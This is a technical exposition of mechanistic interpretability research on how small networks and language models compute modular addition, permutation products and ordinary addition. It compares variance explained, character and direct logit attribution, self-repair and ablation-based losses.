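The ten sums also nearly determine the score for the logits. Because the ten waves over the candidates are orthogonal, their variances add up to nearly all the variance of the logits, so the logits' score should be about the average of the ten percentages, weighted by variance. With the published coefficients, this average is 96.5%, close to the reported 95%. The difference may come from a constant bias toward certain answers or from the skip connection around the neurons, since neither has to appear in the ten sums.

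No such rule links the other rows of the first table, and averaging them would be meaningless. A count of neurons above a threshold is not a share of variance, and a neuron with tiny output weights counts the same as one that dominates the logits. The fit to the weight matrix would be the same whatever the neurons computed. The test for a neuron allows 12 terms and the test for a weighted sum allows only one, so the neuron test is easier to pass.

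### Other seeds, depths and moduli

Retraining from four other random starting points gave weighted sums that fitted equally well, with scores from 92.7% to 99.3%. Nanda and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus. In some runs they also replaced weight decay, a constant pressure towards small weights, with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. For the networks that learned to add unseen pairs, they refitted the cosines to the logits:

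| Networks | Runs | Key frequencies | Variance of the logits explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 90% of the pairs for training | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9% to 99.0% |
| two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0% to 91.8% |
| p = 53 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 88.5% to 98.2% |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 95.2% to 98.5% |
| dropout of 50% of the neurons | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1% to 89.4% |
| dropout of 20% of the neurons | 3 | 8 or 9 | 71.3% to 74.2% |

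Most one-layer networks with weight decay score above 90%. Two-layer networks score somewhat lower, and networks trained with mild dropout score much lower, even though they use more frequencies. The dropout networks also add slightly less accurately, at about 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of its computation.

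The lowest score is harder to attribute to poor training. The network trained on 80% of the pairs adds with over 99.95% accuracy, and its test loss is of the same order as its neighbours'. Yet its two key frequencies explain only 63.9% of the variance in its logits, compared with an average of 94.1% for its weighted sums. If the neuron-to-logit map contained only those two frequencies, the logits would also score about 94%. Most of the unexplained third must therefore come from parts of the map outside those frequencies. Probably one or more other frequencies fell below the cut-off for counting as key. In that case, the low score reflects a choice in the analysis more than a different kind of network. Fitting the logits with every frequency would show whether this is right.

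Two other runs show how a single poor fit can lower an unweighted average. With 40% and 50% of the pairs used for training, the variance explained averages 83.3% and 85.2% across the weighted sums, with standard deviations of 26 and 28 percentage points. Nine sums near 95% and one near zero would give almost exactly the mean and standard deviation of the 50% run. The cosines still explain 94.9% and 91.2% of the variance in these networks' logits, so whatever they miss in the poorly fitted sum carries little of that variance.

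### Coarser weights and more frequencies

Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, trained a transformer of the same dimensions with p = 113, but allowed only the weights −1 and +1 in all layers except the embedding and the last. Li hoped that discrete weights would lead to a discrete algorithm that is easier to read. Instead, the network showed the familiar peaks at a few frequencies, with more noise between them, and single frequencies explained its neurons visibly less well. A ternary version, which also allows the weight 0, fell between the binary and full-precision networks. The binary network's test loss was around 0.01, some 40,000 times that of the network of Nanda and colleagues, and it trained for a quarter as long, so some of the noise may come from unfinished training. Li also grants that periodic structure doesn't show exactly which algorithm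 the network learned.

By contrast, the weights themselves are almost perfect cosines in the two-layer networks of He and colleagues, with p = 23. Each neuron has one cosine over the inputs and another over the candidates, with the same frequency and twice the phase. Within each frequency, the phases are spread evenly around the circle, which is the condition for the unwanted terms to cancel. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and an experiment after training showed that accuracy depends on the |x|/2 term. Replacing the ReLU with |x| or x² left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x reduced accuracy to 4.1%, which is chance level for 23 candidates. In the idealised neuron above, the useless linear term accounts for three quarters of the variance.

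But these networks spread themselves over all 11 frequencies, so a few frequencies can't account for much. He and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of neurons, using every frequency with evenly spread phases gives the largest gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Their idealised version with squaring neurons would do badly on the usual fit for a second reason, the false peaks at 2a and 2b. At each frequency, the two waves behind these peaks have half the coefficient of cos(w(a+b−c)), and all three waves are orthogonal over the complete table. The share of cos(w(a+b−c)) in the variance is therefore

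1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3

Fitting cos(w(a+b−c)) at all 11 frequencies would explain 66.7% of the variance, and fitting it at five would explain 30.3%, even though this network adds without error and we know every term in its output. Including the other two waves in the formula would raise the score to 100%. The transformer with p = 113 evidently has no false peaks of this size, because they would have lowered the score for its weighted sums to about 67% too. For the same reason, such peaks can't explain the run that scored 63.9%.

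### A neuron that does not settle

He and colleagues attribute each neuron's single frequency to a competition in which all its frequencies grow during training and the one with the best start outgrows the others. Training on modular addition does not always have this effect, as Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* for a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on the complete table without weight decay.

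In this construction, only the pair (0, 0) initially activates the neuron. Its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is negative, and its other output weights are zero. Activating the neuron therefore lowers the correct logit, so training reduces the activation. After a finite time the activation reaches zero, no pair activates the neuron, and the weights stop changing. Once we subtract their means, the input and output weights contain only a spike at 0. Every frequency then has the same share of the weights' squared size, as in an exact lookup table. That share is 2/(p−1), which is 1/2 for p = 5 and 1/56 for p = 113.

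Any starting point in a region around this one leads to the same outcome, so random starting weights have a probability above zero of doing so, though Memana doesn't estimate that probability. An appendix that Memana developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol adds a neuron that stays active and memorises one entry of the table, with the same even spread of frequencies. The appendix also extends the result to ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps, but not to optimisers such as Adam or to activation functions that are positive everywhere.

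A single neuron cannot solve the task, so the counterexample does not weaken the fits to larger networks above. But it does mean we cannot assume that neurons are single-frequency on the grounds that theory guarantees it. A silent neuron would also have no effect on the logits, so it could lower the number of neurons that fit without changing the fit to the logits.

### Language models that add ordinary numbers

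The same waves appear when addition is only part of a task. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "b = 17, b + 19", with sums taken modulo 59, so the network has to look up a variable before it can add. The inputs to its neurons almost perfectly match a cosine in one operand plus a cosine in the other. This fit was measured before the ReLU and isn't comparable with the count of 433. A test of accuracy is more persuasive. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the part of the network that does the adding and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it was right on all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%).

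Language models trained on ordinary text learn ordinary addition, which has no modulus to suggest a circle. But decimal notation is periodic, because the last digit repeats every ten numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it reached 99.7% accuracy on unseen sums. They converted the output of each layer into logits for the numbers up to 520 and took the Fourier transform of those logits. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

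For 15 + 93, the long waves favour numbers in the region of 108 without hitting it exactly. The short ones pick out numbers that are even or end in 8. Adding the five largest waves in the final logits already gives a peak at 108. That is one example, however, and Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on the whole test set by filtering out waves and measuring the accuracy:

| Filtered part | Without the long waves | Without the short waves |
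|---|---|---|
| attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| neuron layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also take the form the Fourier account predicts. Without the long waves in the neuron layers, the model is typically off by 10, 50 or 100 and still gets the last digit right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, it misses by less than 6. But the short-wave filter removes roughly 210 of the 260 frequencies, not just the four that stand out, so the experiment shows that the model needs short waves but not whether those four would be enough.

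These waves come from the earlier training on text. When the same model was trained only on the sums, from random weights, it showed no such peaks and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller version, reached 54% from scratch but 100% when given number embeddings from a model pretrained on text. In the toy networks, by contrast, training on the task itself produces the waves.

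*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) compares the Fourier description with an alternative of the same size, which filtering does not do, in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B). The paper approximates the internal representation of each number a from 0 to 99 by a combination of nine functions: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. It calls this shape a generalised helix, because a line and one circle together make a helix.

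They scored the fit by its effect on the answer. They gave the model a sum such as a′ + b, replaced its representation of a′ with the fitted helix for a, and measured how far the logit of a + b rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The main baseline was principal component analysis (PCA) with nine components, which finds the nine directions that capture the most variance. They also tried a polynomial with nine terms, and the model's actual representation of a as an upper reference. For each method, these are the rises at the best layer of GPT-J:

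| Task | Actual representation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a times 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect and PCA 74%. PCA explains at least as much variance as any other nine-dimensional linear fit to the same data, so the helix preserves more of what the model uses despite having an equal or lower FVE. The helix also has one fewer usable dimension, because its sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answer, which is evidence against the nine functions being flexible enough to fit any data. PCA does better on three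 of the other tasks, though, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations probably contain further structure.

This evidence is much weaker than the claim about the toy network, where five weights reproduce 95% of the variance in 1.4 million logits, which cover every possible input. The 86% is for one logit, on a sample of prompts that the models answer correctly, and GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these sums right. The nine functions are fitted to only 100 numbers, so they would explain 8% or 9% of the variance in pure noise. The evidence is also weaker further into the model. In GPT-J, about 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the prompts, and replacing the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves preserves roughly three quarters of their performance. The helix for a + b has less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose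 that the models use the same trigonometric identities as the Fourier algorithm to turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, but they were unable to isolate that step.

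## What is logit attribution, and what did it find in networks that multiply permutations?

Researchers use the name "logit attribution" for two calculations that divide a network's logits into parts. Character attribution divides the logit table among mathematical functions, the characters of the group's irreps, and requires only the network's inputs and outputs. Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the components that add to it, such as attention heads and neurons, so it also requires the weights and activations. Chughtai and colleagues use the name for character attribution, while researchers who study language models usually use it for direct logit attribution.

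### Dividing the logits among characters

Chughtai and colleagues attribute the logits of their main S₅ network to characters by measuring logit similarity, the correlation between the logit table and each character. The network has two key irreps, the sign (with a similarity of 0.509) and the standard (0.767), which together explain 84.8% of the variance. The other four non-trivial irreps have a logit similarity of zero.

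We can also think of this calculation as taking averages. The permutations in S₅ come in seven kinds, and a character has the same value for all permutations of one kind. There are also seven irreps, and their characters can be combined to give any function that depends only on the kind. Fitting all the characters to the logit table is therefore the same as averaging the logits over all cases in which abc⁻¹ is of the same kind. The correlations even tell us what the averages are. Measured in standard deviations of the logits, each average is 0.509 times the sign plus 0.767 times the standard character:

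| abc⁻¹ | Candidates | Average logit |
|---|---|---|
| identity (c is right) | 1 | 3.58 |
| one swap | 10 | 1.03 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0.51 |
| 3-cycle | 20 | 1.28 |
| 3-cycle and a swap | 20 | −1.28 |
| 4-cycle | 30 | −0.51 |
| 5-cycle | 24 | −0.26 |

On average, the right answer's logit is 2.3 standard deviations above those of the next-highest candidates, the 20 that differ from it by a 3-cycle. Individual logits scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of about 0.39. No other character explains any of the variance, so this scatter makes up all of the remaining 15.2%. For example, the ten candidates that are one swap away from the right answer don't all get the same logit, and no weighted sum of characters can describe such differences.

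The correlations don't determine how the network produces its logits, because Stander and colleagues explain the same correlations by a mechanism based on cosets. Identifying the mechanism requires looking at the weights.

### The same irreps inside the network

An embedding assigns a list of numbers to each of the 120 permutations, so any one position in the list is a function on the group. Chughtai and colleagues divided the squared size of these functions among the irreps, much as a Fourier transform divides energy among frequencies. They did this for both input embeddings and for the unembedding, the matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits. An irrep of dimension d spans d² of the 120 dimensions, so it would get a share of d²/120 in a random matrix:

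| Irrep | Random matrix | Each input embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 0.8% | 6.95% | 9.58% |
| standard | 13.3% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| everything else | 85.8% | 0.00% | 5.96% |

The same two irreps appear at both the input and output of the network. The input embeddings contain practically nothing else, so the neurons receive only a permutation's sign and the 16 entries of its standard matrix. The standard irrep is faithful, meaning that its matrix identifies the permutation completely, so a network could still memorise the whole multiplication table from these inputs. Determining whether it multiplies the matrices instead requires examining the neurons.

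Of the 128 neurons, seven handle only the sign, 119 handle only the standard irrep, and two are never active. The sign neurons are simple enough to understand completely. Write s for the sign of a and t for the sign of b, each +1 or −1. One of these neurons computes a multiple of ReLU(s+t), which is positive only when both permutations are even. We can also write it as

ReLU(s+t) = ½(1 + s + t + st)

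The product st is the sign of ab, which the network needs. The three varying terms have equal variance, so each should account for a third of the total, and Chughtai and colleagues measured 33.3% for each.

The standard neurons are messier. The entries of ρ(a) explain 39.6% of their variance, those of ρ(b) 37.1%, and those of the product ρ(ab) only 11.3%. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that the remaining 12.1% is a by-product of multiplying matrices with a single layer of ReLUs. The 11.3% is close to the 10.9% of an idealised ReLU neuron's variance that cos(w(a+b)) explains in modular addition, so it is not necessarily a poor result for neurons that compute ρ(ab).

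### One family of circuits, many selections

One network could be a fluke. Chughtai and colleagues therefore trained networks on seven groups, with and without attention, from four random starting points each, which makes 56 networks. Two of the groups are addition modulo 113 and modulo 118. Two more consist of the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. The others are the permutations of five objects, the permutations of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. For each network they measured how much of the variance its own key irreps explain. These are the ranges of the group averages:

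| Part of the network | Without attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| input embeddings | 99.0% to 100% | 94.1% to 99.9% |
| map from neurons to logits | 93.3% to 98.5% | 97.4% to 100% |
| neurons, all terms | 86.4% to 95.8% | 83.6% to 94.6% |
| neurons, ρ(ab) alone | 9.0% to 13.3% | 8.2% to 17.1% |

The figures are similar even though the groups are very different. They depend on how many irreps count as key, because more key irreps span a larger space, which captures more of any embedding. For example, the 15 key frequencies in the network for addition modulo 113 span 30 of the 113 dimensions, so a random embedding would score about 27%, which is still far below 99%.

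The irreps a network uses vary between training runs. Chughtai and colleagues trained their S₅ network from 50 random starting points and counted the key irreps in each. The sign and the standard irrep were the most common. The standard irrep times the sign and the two five-dimensional irreps were less common and appeared about equally often, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks had two key irreps, but some had more. In a separate test with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, the smaller networks often failed to generalise, but size had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks used. Transformers used fewer irreps than networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

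Networks often learned five-dimensional irreps, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to prefer irreps of low dimension. Networks also preferred the standard irrep to the standard irrep times the sign, although the researchers had expected an arbitrary choice between these two four-dimensional irreps. The standard irrep times the sign performs better for the same total size of weights, and the characters show why. Alone, the standard character scores the correct answer 4 and the candidates one swap away 2, a margin of 2. Multiplying by the sign changes the score of those candidates to −2, so the best wrong candidates score 1 and the margin is 3. But if we add the sign character with equal weight, both irreps have a margin of 3. A network that already uses the sign may therefore have little to gain from the better irrep.

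These results bear on universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which the same circuits appear every time, from a weak version, in which all networks draw on one family of circuits but select from it somewhat arbitrarily. Their results support the weak version and count against the strong one. For S₅, every non-trivial irrep except the sign is faithful, so 62 different selections from the six non-trivial irreps could solve the task, and analysing a single network reveals only one of them.

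### Dividing a logit among components

Direct logit attribution relies on a feature of transformers called the residual stream. This is a running list of numbers to which each component adds its output. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, the list has 128 numbers. It starts as an embedding e, the four attention heads add their outputs h₁ to h₄, and each neuron j adds its activation nⱼ times a fixed list of weights wⱼ. To get the logit of candidate c, the network multiplies the final list entry by entry with row c of the unembedding matrix W_U, and adds up the products. Write u for that row. Multiplication distributes over addition, so

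L(a,b,c) = u·e + Σᵢ u·hᵢ + Σⱼ nⱼ(u·wⱼ)

Each term is the direct contribution of one component. The formula is exact because this transformer has no LayerNorm, a rescaling step that most language models apply before the unembedding.

The S₅ network without attention is simpler still, because its logits are sums over neurons and nothing else. The seven sign neurons come in four types, which respond to the four combinations of even and odd inputs. The unembedding gives two types a weight proportional to the sign of c and the other two the opposite weight. With all scales set to 1, they contribute the following amounts to the logit of an even candidate (an odd candidate gets the opposite amounts):

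| Inputs a, b | ReLU(s+t) | ReLU(−s−t) | ReLU(s−t) | ReLU(−s+t) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| odd, odd | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| even, odd | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| odd, even | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The total is always twice the sign of abc⁻¹. Character attribution assigns all of it to the sign irrep for every input. Direct logit attribution assigns it to a single type of neuron, which is different for each combination of inputs. Both are correct, but neither can be worked out from the other without knowing the weights.

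A direct contribution leaves out anything that a component does by way of later components. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, expresses this in one line. If a is the output of an attention head and R(a) is everything that the later layers compute, then (ignoring LayerNorm)

logits = W_U·a + W_U·R(a)

where the first term is the direct effect and the second the indirect effect.

The difference is extreme for the attention heads of the modular-addition transformer. Their direct contributions reach the logits through the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past the neurons. When Nanda and colleagues set this path to zero, accuracy didn't change, and the loss rose only from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 9.1·10⁻⁷. But when they set the outputs of the heads themselves to zero, so that the neurons couldn't use them either, the loss rose to 24.3, compared with 4.7 for guessing with equal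 probabilities. The heads are therefore essential, but almost all of their effect is indirect. The neurons' effect is entirely direct because only the unembedding comes after them, so removing a neuron changes each logit by exactly that neuron's direct contribution.

### Normalisation

Language models usually have dozens of layers and a LayerNorm before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the residual stream, divides by the standard deviation, and applies fixed weights. Only the division complicates attribution, because the standard deviation depends on all the components together. Direct logit attribution therefore holds the standard deviation fixed at its value in the normal run.

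Suppose the divisor is 10, the correct logit is 12, and a head contributes 2 of the 12. If removing the head lowers the divisor to 9.5, the other 10 units of the logit grow to about 10.5. The head's true direct effect is about 1.5, so attribution overstates it by about a third.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For every attention head, they computed the attribution to the correct next token and the exact direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and applying LayerNorm again. Across 1,000 passages of text, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

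They then removed LayerNorm from the model by replacing the divisors with constants, one LayerNorm at a time, and continuing to train so that the model could adjust. The error fell to exactly zero, as expected from the algebra. Loss on held-out text was slightly higher, at 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm makes direct effects exact in GPT-2 too, but it doesn't address indirect effects.

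It also helps to measure the margin between the correct logit and its closest rival instead of the correct logit alone. If removing a component raises the correct logit from 100 to 105 and its rival from 98 to 102.9, just by rescaling, the component seems to have had a large negative effect on the correct logit, but the margin only changes from 2 to 2.1. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, recommends measuring the margin for this reason. In GPT-2, the ratio between the actual change in the raw logit and the change that attribution predicted was even negative.

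### Contributions that cancel

Direct contributions can be positive or negative, so the number of components that seem to matter depends on how we count them. If one component contributes 6, another contributes 4, four contribute 1 each and four contribute −1 each, the net logit is 10. We then need two components to reach 90% of the net logit, five to reach 90% of the sum of the positive contributions, and nine to reach 90% of the sum of the absolute values.

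Oskin did this count for a language model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, which has 46,080 components if each neuron and each attention-head channel counts as one. The median over 115 predictions was 53 components by the net count, 11,974 by the positive count, and 23,971 by the absolute count. The contributions against the predicted token were typically 20 times as large as the net logit.

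Oskin argues that the net count is right and that most of the opposing contributions are side effects of how the model moves data between layers. Experiments give some support for this, since removing the top contributors changed the prediction (13 were enough in the median case), while removing equally many random components rarely did. But the net count depends on tens of thousands of other contributions continuing to cancel. The sign neurons are a small example of such cancellation. Two thirds of each neuron's variance comes from s and t separately, and these parts cancel when the network adds the neuron to one that responds to the opposite signs, as with ReLU(s+t) and ReLU(−s−t).

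### Output that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution can also assign a large contribution to a component that has no real role in the prediction. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. The output of L0H2, an attention head in the first layer, stays in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write roughly the negative of that output, which removes about 91% of it.

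To check that these heads respond to L0H2 and don't cancel it by coincidence, Janiak and colleagues removed L0H2's output from the inputs that determine what the six heads write. With this change, 91% of L0H2's output remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in a normal run.

The attributions largely cancel too. Janiak and colleagues calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the difference between the logits of the model's top two predictions, and how much the six heads contributed by erasing its output. The correlation between the two was −0.70, and the erasing heads removed about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

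Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which the model's top prediction happened to match L0H2's output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" here. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its attribution stayed the same, so the head could not have been using anything in the prompt. For four other heads with high attributions, the same replacement changed the attribution drastically, as expected of heads that respond to the prompt.

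The arithmetic in this example is correct, and the terms for L0H2 and the erasing heads add up to the right total. The mistake is interpreting one term separately from the terms that depend on it. Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in one small model, and they recommend averaging over varied prompts and checking attributions with interventions.

### Self-repair

The obvious check is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and running the rest of the model again. In language models, the result often disagrees with direct logit attribution, because later components change what they do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

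self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text typically reduces that effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using the kind of text such models are trained on. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Any simple correction, such as doubling the effect measured by ablation, would therefore fail.

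Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms, the first of which is LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. This offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough indication. The effect also depends on how the head is removed. Setting its output to zero tends to shrink the stream more than replacing it with the head's output on other text. Zeroing can even raise the correct logit when the head had been contributing to it.

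The other mechanism is erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. The early component has a direct effect of 1, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the later subtraction disappears too. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the erasure to small sets of neurons, which differ between prompts. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

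Rushing and Nanda now think that some of the repair is a by-product of putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, though they first assumed it was a backup system. Ablation is therefore not a definitive standard for judging attribution. If later layers fully make up for the loss of a head with a large direct effect, the head is important by attribution but unimportant by ablation.

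More recent measurements also show a large discrepancy. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct contributions, the logit of the predicted token fell by 42%, 50% and 47% of the sum of their contributions. He also kept a few components active at the position of the prediction and set all the others there to zero. A search found sets, with a median size of eight, that still produced the same token, but sets of the same size made up of the largest direct contributors did so for only 7% of the predictions. Many of these contributors can't contribute anything without input from other components, just as the neurons in the modular-addition transformer need its attention heads.

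## Does the variance explained show which parts of the output matter for the answer?

Whether a network answers correctly depends only on whether the margin is positive. The FVE averages over the whole logit table and gives a wrong candidate's logit the same weight as the right one's. A component can therefore account for most of the variance but contribute little to the answer, and the network may be unable to answer correctly without a component that accounts for little of it.

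### Nine tenths of the variance, half of the margin

Take p = 5 again and write d for a+b−c mod 5, so that the right answer is at d = 0. Suppose that the logits are 3cos(2πd/5) + cos(4πd/5):

| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first wave | 3 | 0.93 | −2.43 | −2.43 | 0.93 |
| second wave | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| logit | 4 | 0.12 | −2.12 | −2.12 | 0.12 |

The squares of a cosine add up to 2.5 over the five points. The first wave's squares therefore add up to 9 · 2.5 = 22.5, and the second wave's to 2.5. Because the waves are orthogonal, the first accounts for 22.5/25 = 90% of the variance.

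The closest wrong candidates are at d = 1 and d = 4, so the margin is 4 − 0.12 = 3.88. The first wave contributes 3 − 0.93 = 2.07, only 53% of the margin, and the second contributes 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.

To calculate the loss, we need the gap between the correct logit and each wrong one. The loss is the logarithm of one plus the sum of exp(−gap) over the wrong candidates:

both waves: ln(1 + 2e^(−3.88) + 2e^(−6.12)) = 0.045

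first wave only: ln(1 + 2e^(−2.07) + 2e^(−5.43)) = 0.231

Dropping the second wave removes a tenth of the variance but multiplies the loss by five and lowers the probability of the right answer from 96% to 79%.

The two measures disagree partly because variance depends on the square of a wave's coefficient, while the margin depends on the coefficient itself. A wave a third as tall has a ninth of the variance. Position also matters, because more than half of the first wave's variance is at d = 2 and d = 3, where the wrong candidates were already far below the correct answer. The second wave is lowest where the closest wrong candidates are.

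For a more extreme case, suppose that a network's logits on the permutation group S₅ were ten times the sign character plus the standard character. The sign character would account for 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. But it gives 60 candidates the same top score, so the network would be right only one time in 60 without the standard character, which accounts for the other 1%. When both characters are included, the correct answer always scores highest, by a margin of 3.

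### Restricted and excluded loss

The obvious way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and measure the loss. Nanda and colleagues defined two losses of this kind, mainly to track a network through training, but their final values are useful here.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the described components remain. To measure it, Nanda and colleagues write the logits as sums of waves in a and b, keep the constant term and the waves in a+b at the key frequencies, and set everything else to zero. A low restricted loss means that the described components are sufficient. Excluded loss is the loss when they remove the key frequencies and keep the rest, and a high value means that the described components are necessary. They measure excluded loss on the training pairs, because a network that had memorised those pairs should still get them right without a few frequencies.

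Chughtai and colleagues use the same names for an operation one step earlier in the network. They keep or remove the entries of ρ(ab) for the key irreps in the neurons, then apply the output weights to get logits. These logits can contain more than the characters, so their restricted loss isn't exactly the loss of the character formula.

### What happens to the adder

Nanda and colleagues made several such changes to their main network, the transformer with p = 113 and five key frequencies. A network that gave all 113 possible answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or 4.73.

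| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4·10⁻⁷ |
| replace the logits with the five fitted cosines | 4.7·10⁻⁸ |
| keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2·10⁻⁸ |
| replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5·10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the key waves in a+b in each neuron | 5.5·10⁻⁸ |
| keep only the ten key directions of the neuron-to-logit map | 1.2·10⁻⁷ |
| remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

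The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits, and the network does slightly better without the other 5%. In the last and most informative pair of results, the network adds as well as before with only the ten key directions, and does worse than a uniform guess with everything except those directions. With the other four random seeds, keeping only the key frequencies also lowered the loss, from about 2·10⁻⁷ to about 6·10⁻⁸, and removing them raised it to between 6.5 and 11.

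Variance explained would have been a bad guide to which parts of the neurons' output matter for the answer. In an idealised ReLU neuron, the wave in a+b accounts for only about 11% of the variance, yet the network improved when Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from each neuron.

They also removed one frequency at a time from the logits. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. But a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of experiment on networks that process their inputs one after another. With one frequency removed, the network could still compute the correct answer from the others, but performance fell steadily to chance as more were removed.

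So the group of frequencies was essential to that network, though no single frequency was. Likewise, in the example with p = 5, either wave alone ranks the right answer first, so removing just one would never change an answer. Someone who removes components one at a time and counts wrong answers could conclude that none of them matter.

Two theoretical results explain what the additional frequencies do. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that on the order of log n frequencies are enough for a margin on the order of log n, where n is the modulus, although a network can solve the task with one. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) calculates the loss of an exact solution that may use only some of the frequencies. If the logits can be arbitrarily large, the loss reaches zero with very few frequencies, because scaling up the logits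 turns any positive margin into a large one. If the overall size of the logits is fixed, the loss falls as the number of frequencies grows, because extra frequencies give a larger margin for logits of the same size.

### The sign and the standard irrep

Chughtai and colleagues did similar experiments on their main S₅ network, where guessing gives a loss of ln 120, or 4.79. The results match the shares of variance badly:

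| Removed | Share of the variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 2.4·10⁻⁶ |
| sign character, from the logits | 25.9% of the logits | 0.0006 |
| standard character, from the logits | 58.8% of the logits | 7.23 |
| both characters, from the logits | 84.8% of the logits | 7.60 |
| ρ(ab) for the sign, from the neurons | 33.3% of the sign neurons | 0.0009 |
| ρ(ab) for the standard irrep, from the neurons | 11.3% of the standard neurons | 7.55 |
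| ρ(a) and ρ(b), from the neurons | 76.7% of the standard neurons | no change |

The standard character explains a little over twice as much of the variance in the logits as the sign does. Removing the standard character makes the network do worse than guessing, while removing the sign leaves the loss at only 0.0006.

The average logits show why. These are the gaps between the right answer and its two closest kinds of rival, in standard deviations of the logits:

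| Rival | Gap from the standard character | Gap from the sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 3-cycle away | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| one swap away | 1.53 | 1.02 | 2.55 |

The right answer differs from its closest rivals by a 3-cycle, which is an even permutation, so dividing up the margin between them would attribute none of it to the sign. But without the sign, the ten candidates one swap away become the closest rivals, and the margin shrinks from 2.30 to 1.53. A component's share of the margin depends on which rival we compare with the right answer, and the closest rival can change when we remove the component.

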